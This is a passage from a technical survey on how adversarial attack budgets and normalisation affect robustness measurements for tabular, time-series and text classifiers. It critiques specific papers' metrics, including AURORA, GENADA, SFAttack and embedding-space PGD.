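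He and colleagues conclude that attacks which look for the smallest change are generally less perceptible than FGSM and PGD. Their figures support this better for Carlini and Wagner's attack than for DeepFool. Even so, some of the low averages for Carlini and Wagner's attack may come from failed attempts that hardly moved the row, since on Adult it fooled the neural network only 45% of the time. DeepFool moved rows further than FGSM there, with an $L_2$ size of 0.96 against 0.57. It also changed one COMPAS record from an 80-year-old with no prior offences to an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age category at "Greater than 45".

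### AURORA's distance-adjusted success rate

The measures above sit beside the success rate. AURORA, a tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, builds distance into the rate itself. It adds the Euclidean distance over scaled numerical features to the number of one-hot entries that changed, and compares the total $D$ with a threshold:

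$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} |\mathrm{median}(X_j)|,$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. A category switch changes two one-hot entries, hence the 2. If $x$ is the amount by which $D$ exceeds $T$, or zero if it doesn't, AURORA multiplies the success rate by

$$A = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = 0,\\ 1 - 0.9\,x/T & \text{if } 0 < x \le T,\\ \dfrac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)} & \text{if } x > T. \end{cases}$$

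For example, with $T = 4$ and $D = 6$, the success rate falls to 55% of its original value. Once $D$ exceeds the threshold, AURORA also adds a penalty to $D$ for each broken category.

Silva and colleagues tested a tree-based detector of network intrusions with two numerical and two categorical features. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, changed 81.8% of predictions in its original form, but it filled the category columns with values as high as 247,739. Its distance was 147, against a threshold of 4.03, and adjusting for distance reduced its success rate to 0.12%. A version that repaired the categories changed 42.9% of predictions, and the adjustment did not lower that rate.

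Discounting the first result is sensible, but the threshold limited attacks much less than its formula suggests. The two categorical features contribute 4 to it and the medians about 0.03. Valid category switches add up to at most $2C$, so they can't exceed the threshold by themselves, and an attack can change every category in the row without penalty.

The medians are a strange yardstick in any case. A median says where a feature is centred, while a plausible change depends on how much the feature varies. Take a table with income as its only column, a minimum of 0, a range of 1,000,000, a mean of 30,000, a median of 25,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. An attack raises every income by 10,000 and succeeds on 80% of rows:

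| Coding of income | Distance | Threshold | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 10,000 | 25,000 | 80% |
| Min-max scaled | 0.01 | 0.025 | 80% |
| Z-scored | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Centred on the median, divided by the standard deviation | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

The attack and the model are the same in every row. Centring moves the median, and with it the threshold, towards zero. In a purely numerical table with symmetric, z-scored features, every attack would therefore get an adjusted rate of about zero, and every model would look robust.

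Units matter too if the features are unscaled. Suppose the table has one more categorical feature and the attack raises income by 60,000. With income in single units, the threshold is 25,002 and the attack's success rate falls to about 6% of its original value. With income in millions, the threshold is 2.025, the distance is 0.06, and the success rate is unchanged. Silva and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling numerical features, but they don't specify the scaler, and the table above shows how much depends on that choice. Dividing by a measure of spread, such as the interquartile range, would at least be unaffected by centring.

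A more serious problem is that the adjustment raises a model's score when the attacks produce implausible rows, which are weak evidence that the model is fragile but no evidence that it is safe. AURORA combines its rates into a score from 0 to 100. The intrusion detector's worst-case score was 13 ("not robust") against attacks that respect categories and 73 ("robust") against the original, unconstrained attacks. Silva and colleagues warn against reading the higher figure as real robustness.

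### Choosing a budget

The usual objection to cost budgets is that someone has to make up the costs. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that costs set by hand can't carry over from one domain to another. In their comparison of earlier attacks on tables, only Kireev and colleagues' attack needs costs set by hand. Their own attack, CaFA, combines a range-scaled $L_\infty$ limit with a small number of changed features, and a program can compute both measures for any table. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that a defender has to guess the attacker's costs, budget and gains, and that little is known about what happens when the guesses are wrong.

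A defender of costs might answer that we should not overrate the norm here, because choosing epsilon also takes domain knowledge.

Kireev and colleagues make this point, and a norm also carries implicit assumptions about cost. An $L_1$ budget on z-scored features treats a change of one standard deviation in income as costing the attacker the same as one in age. The cost estimates don't have to be exact. If a model withstands attacks when the defender sets every cost at or below its true value, it will also withstand attackers who pay more.

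It is fair to complain that dollar budgets are hard to compare across datasets. Ten dollars buys an attacker a new device and a new email domain for a card payment, but only one new phone number for a home loan. A norm budget can at least be set to the same number for both datasets, although, as the section on scaling showed, that number may not mean the same thing in both.

A norm is usually good enough for comparing two models or two training methods on a single table, provided that both face the same limits in the original units. It also suits questions about measurement error, where the limit can come from the known accuracy of an instrument. A bank that wants to know whether fraud would be profitable needs to know what the changes cost the attacker and, if the sums at stake vary a lot between rows, what the attacker gains. Reporting the attack's success at a range of costs lets readers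 apply their own budget, and repeating the attack with prices halved and doubled shows how much the result depends on the estimated prices.

Sparsity and deviation are only indirect measures of whether a person or program would notice the change. Where an outlier detector or a manual review already screens the model's inputs, running the attacked rows through it measures detection directly. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only one of the 53 studies they examined measured success by the money a bank lost.

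## How are the attacks applied to time series?

A price list for changing features suits a table because each column is a separate thing for an attacker to change. In a time series, the features are repeated readings of the same few quantities. Each quantity, such as temperature, is called a channel, and a recording with $T$ time steps and $C$ channels is a grid of $T \times C$ numbers.

FGSM and PGD run unchanged on a grid of channels and time steps. The gradient has one entry per reading, and FGSM moves every reading up or down by $\epsilon$. Readings in the same channel share a unit, so one budget per channel makes sense, much as it does for pixels. But time-series pipelines often normalise each recording by its own statistics, which affects the size of the budget and which changes reach the model.

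### Budgets per dataset, per series and per channel

*A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) distinguishes dataset-level normalisation, which computes one shift and one scale per channel from all the data, from instance-level normalisation, which computes them separately for each window of readings. A pipeline could also pool the channels and use a single mean and standard deviation for the whole recording.

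Suppose a machine's temperature has a standard deviation of 8 °C across a dataset, but only 0.5 °C within one recording. For its vibration, the figures are 2 and 1.5 mm/s. In that recording the temperature averages 60 °C and the vibration 4 mm/s. With z-scoring and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker may make these changes:

| Statistics come from | Temperature (°C) | Vibration (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset, each channel | 0.8 | 0.2 |
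| This recording, each channel | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| This recording, channels pooled | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Pooling lets the vibration move by almost twice its own standard deviation, because the gap between 60 and 4 dominates the pooled figure.

If each recording is normalised with its own statistics, a fixed budget is small in original units for recordings that vary little and large for those that vary a lot. If the limit should instead represent a fixed sensor error $r$, the budget for a channel with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $r/\sigma$. An error of 0.2 °C then gives a budget of 0.4 in this recording, but 20 in one where $\sigma$ is 0.01 °C. The larger budget is correct because z-scoring a nearly flat channel magnifies its noise by that much.

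Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) attacked anomaly detectors for satellites and servers in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, using data with up to 55 channels. They point out that sensor readings have no fixed range like a pixel's 0 to 255, and justify a budget of 0.1 by standardising the data. Standardising makes the budget a tenth of a standard deviation, but it doesn't show that every sensor could plausibly be off by that much at once.

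Some channels, such as power consumption, can't be negative. With instance-level normalisation, this lower limit of zero becomes $-\mu/\sigma$ after z-scoring, so the clipping bound differs between recordings.

### Epsilon as a share of the series

For a series z-scored on its own, an $L_\infty$ budget has a simple meaning. The series $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so its squared readings average 1 and its Euclidean length is

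$$\|z\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t z_t^2} = \sqrt{T}.$$

If an attack moves every reading by exactly $\epsilon$, the length of the change is $\|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{T}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|z\|_2} = \epsilon,$$

whatever the number of readings. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the perturbation is a tenth as long as the series and has 1% of its power. The same holds for several channels if each is z-scored separately.

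The effect on a classifier depends on the length of the series, because small changes add up across readings as they do across pixels or columns. With equal weights, FGSM shifts a linear score about 5 times as far as random noise does for a series of 24 readings, and about 22 times as far for a series of 500.

### When the pipeline normalises again

Many experiments add the perturbation to a series that is already normalised and pass the result straight to the network. A deployed system normalises whatever comes from the sensor. If it z-scores the attacked series $z + \delta$ again, the network receives

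$$z' = \frac{z + \delta - \bar\delta}{\sqrt{1 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(z,\delta) + \mathrm{var}(\delta)}},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average change.

If $\delta$ is a constant shift, it equals its own average and both extra terms under the root are zero, so $z' = z$ and the attack has no effect. Stretching the series also has no effect, because with $\delta = 0.1z$ the numerator is $1.1z$ and the denominator is 1.1.

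Normalising again only partly removes other changes. A rapid zigzag of $\pm 0.1$ that is uncorrelated with the series remains almost entirely, because it only raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.005. A square wave of $\pm 0.1$ in phase with a sine wave resembles a stretch, so normalising again leaves a change with only about 40% of the original $L_2$ norm.

Including the normalisation in the attack solves this problem. Adding a constant to any channel of the raw signal then doesn't change the loss, so the gradient's entries sum to zero within each channel. Unless the gradient vanishes, FGSM will raise some readings and lower others instead of putting its whole budget into a shift that the pipeline would remove.

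### Gradients through convolutional and recurrent networks

A convolutional classifier slides short filters along the series. Each reading affects the output through every filter position that covers it, and the gradient for that reading is the sum of those effects.

A recurrent classifier reads the series in order and updates a hidden state, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. If it predicts from the final state $h_T$, the gradient for the reading at time $t$ is

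$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

Computing this means unrolling the loop into $T$ copies of the same layer. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) argues that the loop prevents direct differentiation and that unrolling is too slow for long series. This seems overstated, since training a recurrent network normally uses the same unrolling.

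More seriously, the product can shrink towards zero. If every step halves the gradient, after 150 steps it is too small for single precision to represent. The computed gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so FGSM doesn't change the earliest readings, even if they matter. Tiny but nonzero gradients are harmless for FGSM, which uses only their signs, but an $L_2$ step would use almost its whole budget on the latest readings.

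### Padding, and a test of the whole pipeline

Recordings often differ in length, so programs pad the short ones with zeros. The network processes those zeros like any other input, and the gradient of the loss with respect to them is generally not zero. Without a mask, FGSM therefore adds $\pm\epsilon$ to padded time steps, which contain no measurements.

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) measured how much padding and normalisation matter for a classifier at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Bent crystals there steer stray particles into an absorber, but only when the crystals are at the right angle. As a crystal rotates, two monitors record beam losses, and a convolutional network classifies windows of the two-channel signal to show operators when the angle is right. The pipeline z-scores each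 channel of each window and pads the window to 630 steps.

Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors, while electronic noise affects each one separately. Their budget therefore has two parts:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\left(\epsilon^{\text{com}}_c\, u_t + \epsilon^{\text{ind}}_c\, v_{t,c}\right), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\; |v_{t,c}| \le 1.$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of channel $c$ in the original window, $u_t$ is shared by both channels, and $v_{t,c}$ is separate for each. The budget is 0.10 for $u_t$ and 0.02 for $v_{t,c}$.

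In code, a layer in front of the network takes $u$ and $v$, builds the perturbed signal, normalises it and applies the padding mask. An ordinary PGD library can then attack $u$ and $v$ with a budget of 1. The same method gives each channel its own budget in a library that accepts only one epsilon.

On 296 test windows, the network's accuracy without an attack was 93.9%. Fink and colleagues then ran PGD with parts of this set-up missing, using the libraries Foolbox and ART. They recorded the robust accuracy that each attack reported, and checked every attacked window again in the full pipeline:

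| Missing from the attack | Library | Robust accuracy reported | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Nothing | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Recomputed mean and standard deviation | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Padding mask | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Shared and separate noise | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| All three | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

Checking the results afterwards doesn't correct for a badly specified attack. Without the padding mask, PGD reduced accuracy to 71.6%, which is too low because many of its successes relied on changing the padding. After checking, the figure is 91.9%, which is far too high because the complete attack reduced accuracy to 79.4%. The unmasked attack missed valid changes because it was optimising ones that the pipeline doesn't allow.

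The attacker in the fifth row is stronger and can change each reading in each channel independently by up to 0.12. The check evidently covered only the mask and the size limits, because many of those examples would have failed if it had also required the two channels to move together.

Sliding windows add another constraint, because a reading must have the same value in every window that contains it. If a window of $W$ readings advances one reading at a time, most readings appear in $W$ windows, and attacking each window separately can assign the same reading a different value in each. Fink and colleagues instead optimised one perturbation of the full scan, which changed the prediction from "channeling", the correct alignment, to "partial well" across a run of neighbouring windows. They tried this on a single scan, so the result shows that such errors can persist across windows, but not how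 often they do.

### Eighty-five datasets

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. They attacked a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on all 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, following work on images. On average, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2%, and the Basic Iterative Method, which is PGD without a random start, reduced it by 56.89%.

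For some of the datasets, it is easy to see why someone might attack the classifier. One is used to distinguish Arabica coffee from the cheaper Robusta by its light spectrum, so a seller could profit from passing off Robusta as Arabica. FGSM cut accuracy on this dataset from 100% to 50%. On FordA, where each recording contains 500 readings of engine noise, FGSM and the iterative attack cut accuracy by 57.9% and 70.2%. With larger budgets, FGSM stopped working well on FordA, while the iterative attack brought accuracy almost to zero. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on photographs.

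Short series were harder to attack because they have too few readings for many small changes to accumulate. ItalyPowerDemand, with 24 readings per series, was the second hardest dataset for both attacks, and an example from it needed a budget of at least 0.3. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' explanation is that fewer readings allow less perturbation. That is true of the total perturbation, but for z-scored series, the perturbation at a given budget is the same size relative to the series at any length.

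The attacks used the network's own predictions instead of the true labels. When a prediction was already wrong, they pushed the series away from the wrong class and may have moved some series into the right one. This can make accuracy after the attack look too high, especially for a poor classifier. It may partly explain why accuracy fell on every dataset except one, where the network started at 30%.

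Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also tested the attacked series on a second convolutional network. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% on the FGSM examples and 42.8% on the iterative ones, so the iterative attack lost most of its advantage over FGSM on this network.

### GENADA: one step, many steps or a trained generator

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, replace the search with a second neural network $G$. They train $G$ so that the perturbation $\epsilon \tanh(G(x))$ makes a fixed binary classifier predict the wrong class. Training this version requires the classifier's gradients, but afterwards each attack takes only a forward pass through $G$. An iterative version, iGENADA, applies $G$ several times in smaller steps.

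They compared it with FGSM and ten-step iterative FGSM (iFGSM) at budgets of 0.3 to 0.4, three to four times the budgets in the 2019 study. The three datasets come from the UCR archive, and the classifiers are an LSTM (a recurrent network), PatchTST (a transformer) and ResCNN (a convolutional network). The fooling rate is the share of all test series whose prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

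| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | iFGSM | Better of GENADA and iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
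| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

On GunPoint, ResCNN is the least robust of the three classifiers under iFGSM, which changes 98.9% of its predictions, although it appears to be by far the most robust when tested with FGSM alone.

The LSTM on PowerCons has the opposite problem: the ten-step attack does much worse than the one-step attack. This suggests that the search failed, perhaps because the gradients were too small to guide it or because the loss fell between steps. If the budgets match, including FGSM's point as a candidate and keeping the best point found would guarantee a success rate of at least 36.1%. The generator reached 67.4%, so many more adversarial examples existed.

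iFGSM has the highest rate in six of the nine cases. Each GENADA figure is also the best result among several generator networks, so a single generator would usually do worse. The main advantage of GENADA is speed, which matters less when someone wants to measure robustness than when an attack has to run in real time. It is still a useful check on iFGSM because it searches in a different way.

### Why sign perturbations look like a sawtooth

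An FGSM perturbation jumps by $2\epsilon$ wherever the gradient changes sign between neighbouring readings. A z-scored sine wave that repeats every 100 readings never changes by more than about 0.09 from one reading to the next. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM adds jumps of 0.2, which are easy to see on a plot.

The noise is a sawtooth if the sign alternates often and a square wave if the sign stays the same over long stretches. This probably explains why researchers describe it differently. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, mention a saw-tooth pattern, Baronov and colleagues report visible high-frequency artefacts, and Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, object to low-frequency square waves.

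People also notice changes in a curve more easily than changes in a picture. Wang and colleagues found that a 37.72% change to one pixel of a photograph was hard to spot, but the same change to one reading in a heartbeat recording was obvious.

One remedy is to smooth the perturbation, as the Smooth Gradient Method does by penalising differences between neighbouring changes with a term such as $\lambda \sum_t |\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t|$. According to Li and colleagues, the smoother perturbations are less conspicuous but succeed less often.

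Gu and colleagues go in the other direction and remove the slow components. Their attack, SFAttack, has four main parts:

1. Find the class's shapelet, a short stretch of the series that best separates it from the other classes.
2. Take an $L_2$ gradient step on the shapelet and one a tenth as large on the rest of the series.
3. Split the step into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, set the lowest quarter to zero and restore the original length.
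4. Repeat ten times, aiming for the class of the most similar series with a different label.

To first order, an $L_2$ attack confined to a stretch $S$ of the series raises the loss by $\epsilon \|g_S\|_2$, where $g_S$ is the loss gradient with respect to the values in $S$. The shapelet is therefore a good target only if the gradient is large there. It often should be large, but a network can rely on other parts of the series.

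SFAttack succeeded on 83.7% of series on average, and Gu and colleagues report that its perturbations were about 17.4% smaller than those of earlier attacks. The size comparison is doubtful. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.25 for every attack, but $\epsilon$ limits the change to each reading for FGSM and the $L_2$ size of the whole perturbation for SFAttack. On heartbeat data, SFAttack's reported $L_2$ size is 10.34 against one network, about 41 times its stated limit. For a series of length $T$, FGSM's $L_2$ size should be $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$ whatever the classifier, yet on gesture data it ranges from 18.57 to 22.71 across three classifiers. Either the reported sizes must use some other scale, or the budgets weren't equal.

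Their test of the frequency filter is more informative because it changes only one component. On heartbeat data, removing the filter changed how the perturbation looked, raising its low-frequency part from 2.41 to 5.39, but barely changed the attack's success rate, which went from 82.60% to 82.46%.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result on the 128 datasets of the newer UCR archive. They started from SWAP, an attack that tries to swap the two most likely classes, and added a penalty on low frequencies.

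| Classifier | Success, SWAP | Success with penalty | Mean $L_2$, SWAP | Mean $L_2$ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 73.6% | 73.8% | 1.060 | 0.740 |
| LSTM-FCN | 72.6% | 72.9% | 1.150 | 0.645 |
| MACNN | 58.0% | 59.4% | 0.831 | 0.489 |
| ResNet18 | 90.7% | 90.8% | 0.501 | 0.323 |
| TS2V | 65.1% | 65.3% | 1.361 | 0.855 |

Adding the penalty to SWAP raised the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points, but made successful perturbations 30% to 44% smaller. At the original budget, the penalty therefore mainly affects plausibility. At a tight $L_2$ budget, it could also change the robustness score, because plain SWAP would miss some of the small perturbations that the penalised version finds.

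A strict limit on smoothness or frequency, like a rule between columns, can't make a perfect attack stronger. If adding such a limit raises the success rate at the same norm budget, the original search was weak. If the success rate falls, the model may be more robust to perturbations of that kind, or the limit may have made the search harder.

Smoothing also treats slow changes as plausible, since they could come from sensor drift, while high-pass filtering favours fast changes, which could come from electronic noise. If the pipeline z-scores each series, removing the constant part of the perturbation doesn't weaken the attack, because z-scoring would remove it anyway. Li and colleagues found that two other kinds of preprocessing, Gaussian smoothing and added noise, both reduced attack success, and that noise worked notably well against high-frequency changes. If a deployed system filters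 its signal, the attack should include that filter as well as the normalisation.

TSFool, the attack by Wang and colleagues, assesses plausibility by distance from the classes. It divides the attacked series' distance from the centre of its original class by its distance from the centre of the wrong class, after scaling each distance by the typical spread of that class. A ratio above 1 suggests that the series now resembles the wrong class, so the new prediction may be reasonable. TSFool also selects series to attack that are close to a suitable misclassified example. Its success rate therefore applies only to the selected series and can't be converted into robust accuracy for a whole test set.

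### Forecasting models and a budget scaled by variance

The largest pretrained time-series models are mostly forecasters, which predict future readings instead of a class. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of them on eight datasets, usually giving each model 128 past readings. A forecast has no class label for an attack to change, so they report the relative increase in forecasting error, where 1 means the error doubled.

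Their budget limits both the number of readings changed and the size of each change:

$$\|\delta\|_0 \le rL, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{var}(x),$$

where $L$ is the number of input readings and $r$ is the share that may change, by default the most recent ones. They multiply by the variance to make series with different scales comparable, but variance has squared units. Measured in standard deviations, the limit is $\epsilon\sigma$, which still depends on the unit.

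Suppose electricity demand has a standard deviation of 20 kW. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula allows changes of 200 kW, or ten standard deviations. If the same data are recorded in megawatts, the standard deviation is 0.02 MW and the limit is 0.0002 MW, or only 0.2 kW. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by the standard deviation would give 10 kW in both cases. Unless the data were already standardised or the code differs from the formula, the same $\epsilon$ allows very different attacks on the eight datasets. Comparing models on one dataset is safer because the same limits apply to all of them.

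On every dataset, PGD did far more damage to TimesFM than to the other three models it could attack. TimesFM's error rose by 15 to 49 times its original value, while the largest increase among the others was 1.63 times. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert readings into discrete bins, which rules out a standard gradient attack.

SimBA, a black-box attack that tries changes and keeps those that help, did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD on all eight datasets. PGD must therefore have missed effective perturbations, and TimeMoE was less robust than PGD's increases of 0.04 to 0.81 made it look. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model's gating mechanism, which sends inputs to different subnetworks and may disrupt the gradients.

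Normalisation also works differently in a forecaster. Four of the six models use reversible instance normalisation, which z-scores the input by its own statistics and then reverses the scaling on the forecast. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) describes the reversal as key to giving predictions the correct offset and scale. It also means that an attacker's constant shift of the whole input no longer disappears. Adding 5 to every past reading leaves the normalised input unchanged, but the model adds the 5 back at the end, so the entire forecast rises by 5.

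## How are the attacks applied to text and other token sequences?

The inputs to a text classifier are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so they can't change slightly the way readings in a time series can. As a one-hot vector, a token is one of tens of thousands of categories, all equally far apart. Replacing "good" with a synonym is therefore as large a change as replacing it with "bad". Protein sequences and system event logs have the same structure.

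A network first looks up an embedding for each token, as TabNet does for each category. FGSM and PGD can then change this vector, which often has a few hundred numbers. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) changed embeddings this way to train a recurrent classifier in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, and most later work on embedding attacks builds on their method.

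### One budget for the sequence or one for each token

Let a text have $T$ tokens with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_T$ of $D$ numbers each, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_i$. Miyato and colleagues join the embeddings into one long vector and limit the $L_2$ length of the whole change. A single step is then

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\, \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \|g_j\|_2^2}}.$$

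Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, use the PGD version with the same kind of budget. A per-token budget $\rho$ gives each embedding its own ball:

$$\delta_i = \rho\, \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}.$$

Under the token budget, PGD projects each token separately. The predicted gain is $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2}$ for the sequence budget and $\rho \sum_i \|g_i\|_2$ for the token budget. An attack can use almost all of the sequence budget on one influential word, whereas under the token budget it moves "the" and "terrible" the same distance.

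The two budgets also respond differently to length. Miyato and colleagues measured adversarial loss with $\epsilon = 5$ on IMDB film reviews, which average 239 words. Here is what that budget allows, next to a token budget of 0.5:

| | 20 tokens | 239 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence budget 5, spread evenly: change per token | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Sequence budget 5, all on one token: change to that token | 5 | 5 |
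| Token budget 0.5: length of the whole change | 2.24 | 7.73 |

For a classifier that averages the embeddings, the sequence budget lets an attack move the average by at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{T}$, so longer texts look more robust. The token budget allows a shift of up to $\rho$ at any length. Two models can also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so the same $\epsilon$ sets different limits for them.

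The whole-sequence and per-token budgets are easy to mix up. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) gives Miyato and colleagues' formula for the whole sequence, but its pseudocode divides each token's gradient by that gradient's own norm. With the same epsilon on a 239-word review, the pseudocode's perturbation is about 15 times as long as the formula's.

PGD's random start also needs to be scaled down when the input has many coordinates. A review of 239 words with 256 numbers per word has 61,184 coordinates. If the attack drew the perturbation to each coordinate uniformly from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, the starting perturbation would be about 143 times as long as the budget allows. Zhu and colleagues divide the draw by the square root of the number of coordinates, which gives a typical length of $0.58\epsilon$.

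Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, argue that a single ball for the whole sequence ignores differences between tokens. After each step, they multiply each token's perturbation by its previous size relative to the largest in the sequence. If two tokens have perturbations of length 0.2 and 0.1 and the next step adds 0.1 to each, the new lengths of 0.3 and 0.2 are scaled to 0.3 and 0.1, so the ratio between them grows from two to three. An ordinary $L_2$ step already moves tokens in proportion to their gradients, and Li and Qiu still project onto a ball for the whole sequence, so their scaling changes how the attack searches that ball but leaves its size the same. They then add a second perturbation with its own limit of $\epsilon$, so the total can reach $2\epsilon$. This may be harmless in training, where they use it, but a robustness test that reported $\epsilon$ as its budget could understate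 the perturbation by half.

### Multiplying every embedding by ten

Suppose the layer after the lookup computes $Wx + b$. Multiply all embeddings by $c$ and divide $W$ by $c$, much as Ribeiro and Schön did with the inputs and weights of a linear regression. The classifier gives the same output as before for every text, because $(W/c)(cx) = Wx$. But a perturbation $\delta$ of the new embeddings gives

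$$\frac{W}{c}(cx + \delta) + b = W\left(x + \frac{\delta}{c}\right) + b,$$

so a fixed epsilon is now $c$ times smaller relative to the embeddings. If a change of length 0.3 was enough to flip a prediction, after multiplying by 10 it takes a change of length 3. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$ succeeds on the first version and fails on the second, though no reader or user could tell the two classifiers apart.

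For numerical columns, the remedy was to state the budget in original units. Embeddings have none, since each model learns its own. Adversarial training makes this worse, because a network can reduce its adversarial loss by learning enormous embeddings instead of becoming less sensitive. Miyato and colleagues closed this loophole by z-scoring the embeddings:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}.$$

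Normalisation uses a separate mean and variance for each coordinate, weighting every word by its frequency in the training texts. Multiplying all embeddings by $c$ leaves the normalised embeddings unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $c$. With 256 coordinates of variance 1, a typical embedding has norm 16 and a typical 239-word review has norm about 247, so the budget of 5 is about 2% of the review's norm. Normalising hardly affected ordinary performance, with the baseline's error rate on IMDB at 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

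The frequency weights leave a smaller loophole for rare words. A word that makes up one in 10,000 of the training tokens contributes so little to the variance that its embedding can be up to about 100 standard deviations from the mean in any coordinate. A network could still learn to protect a rare but decisive word from perturbation by placing its embedding far from all the others.

Many transformers contain layer normalisation, which z-scores each vector by its own entries and then applies a learned gain and offset. Before the gain, a vector with $d$ entries has length $\sqrt{d}$, like a series z-scored on its own. This length is 27.7 in BERT-base, a widely used language model whose vectors have 768 entries. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the $\sqrt{d}$ identity in its proofs.

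Whether this fixes the scale of epsilon depends on where the attack acts. BERT adds each token's word, position and segment embeddings and normalises the sum. If the attack changes the word embeddings, before that normalisation, the scale is not fixed. Multiplying all three kinds of embedding by 10 leaves the output practically unchanged, without even the adjustment to $W$ needed in the example above. If the attack acts between the normalisation and the gain, the scale is fixed. If it acts after the gain, the scale is not fixed, because smaller weights in the following layers can cancel a larger gain.

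### What would be a fair budget for two models?

One possible budget is a fixed share of the embeddings' length, $\epsilon = r\|X\|_2$, where $X$ contains all the embeddings of the text. Zhu and colleagues used $r = 0.01$ in one of their checks. The factor $c$ cancels, but the length depends on where the origin is. Adding the same vector $a$ to every embedding and subtracting $Wa$ from the next layer's bias leaves the classifier unchanged. If the embeddings are centred on zero with a typical length of 1, and $a$ has length 3, this shift raises their typical length to 3.16 and more than triples the budget. Measuring lengths from the average embedding avoids this.

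The distance to the nearest other token doesn't depend on the origin at all. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, using the $L_\infty$ norm:

| | Distance to nearest token |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.030 |
| 10th percentile | 0.072 |
| Median | 0.106 |
| 90th percentile | 0.134 |

Their budgets of 0.001 to 0.002 are 1% to 2% of the median distance, but this comparison may mix two scales. Their exact results for BERT-tiny's first layer require no layer normalisation between the perturbation and the attention scores, which suggests that they perturb the vectors after BERT's first normalisation. If the distances come from the raw embedding table, they are on a different scale from the budgets.

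Nearest-token distance also depends on the vocabulary. Adding a misspelling of every word, with an embedding close to that of the correct spelling, would shrink the distances and the budget without changing the classifier's output for existing texts. The nearest token also may not be a synonym. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline model, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", presumably because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence.

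Neither budget accounts for stretching in a single direction. A model can spread its embeddings out along the one direction its classifier depends on and shrink the matching weights, so that a perturbation of the same size changes the output less. The Mahalanobis distance prevents this by dividing by the full covariance of the embeddings. $L_\infty$ also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the embeddings and reversing the rotation in the next layer leaves the model's outputs unchanged but changes which points are in the box. In 768 dimensions, the box extends $\epsilon$ along each axis but $27.7\epsilon$ towards its corners. $L_2$ is the better default for embeddings because their axes are usually arbitrary, unlike the columns of a table.

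The cleanest comparison uses classifiers that share a frozen embedding table and a tokeniser. Models fine-tuned briefly from the same starting point come close.

### Measuring sensitivity around a text

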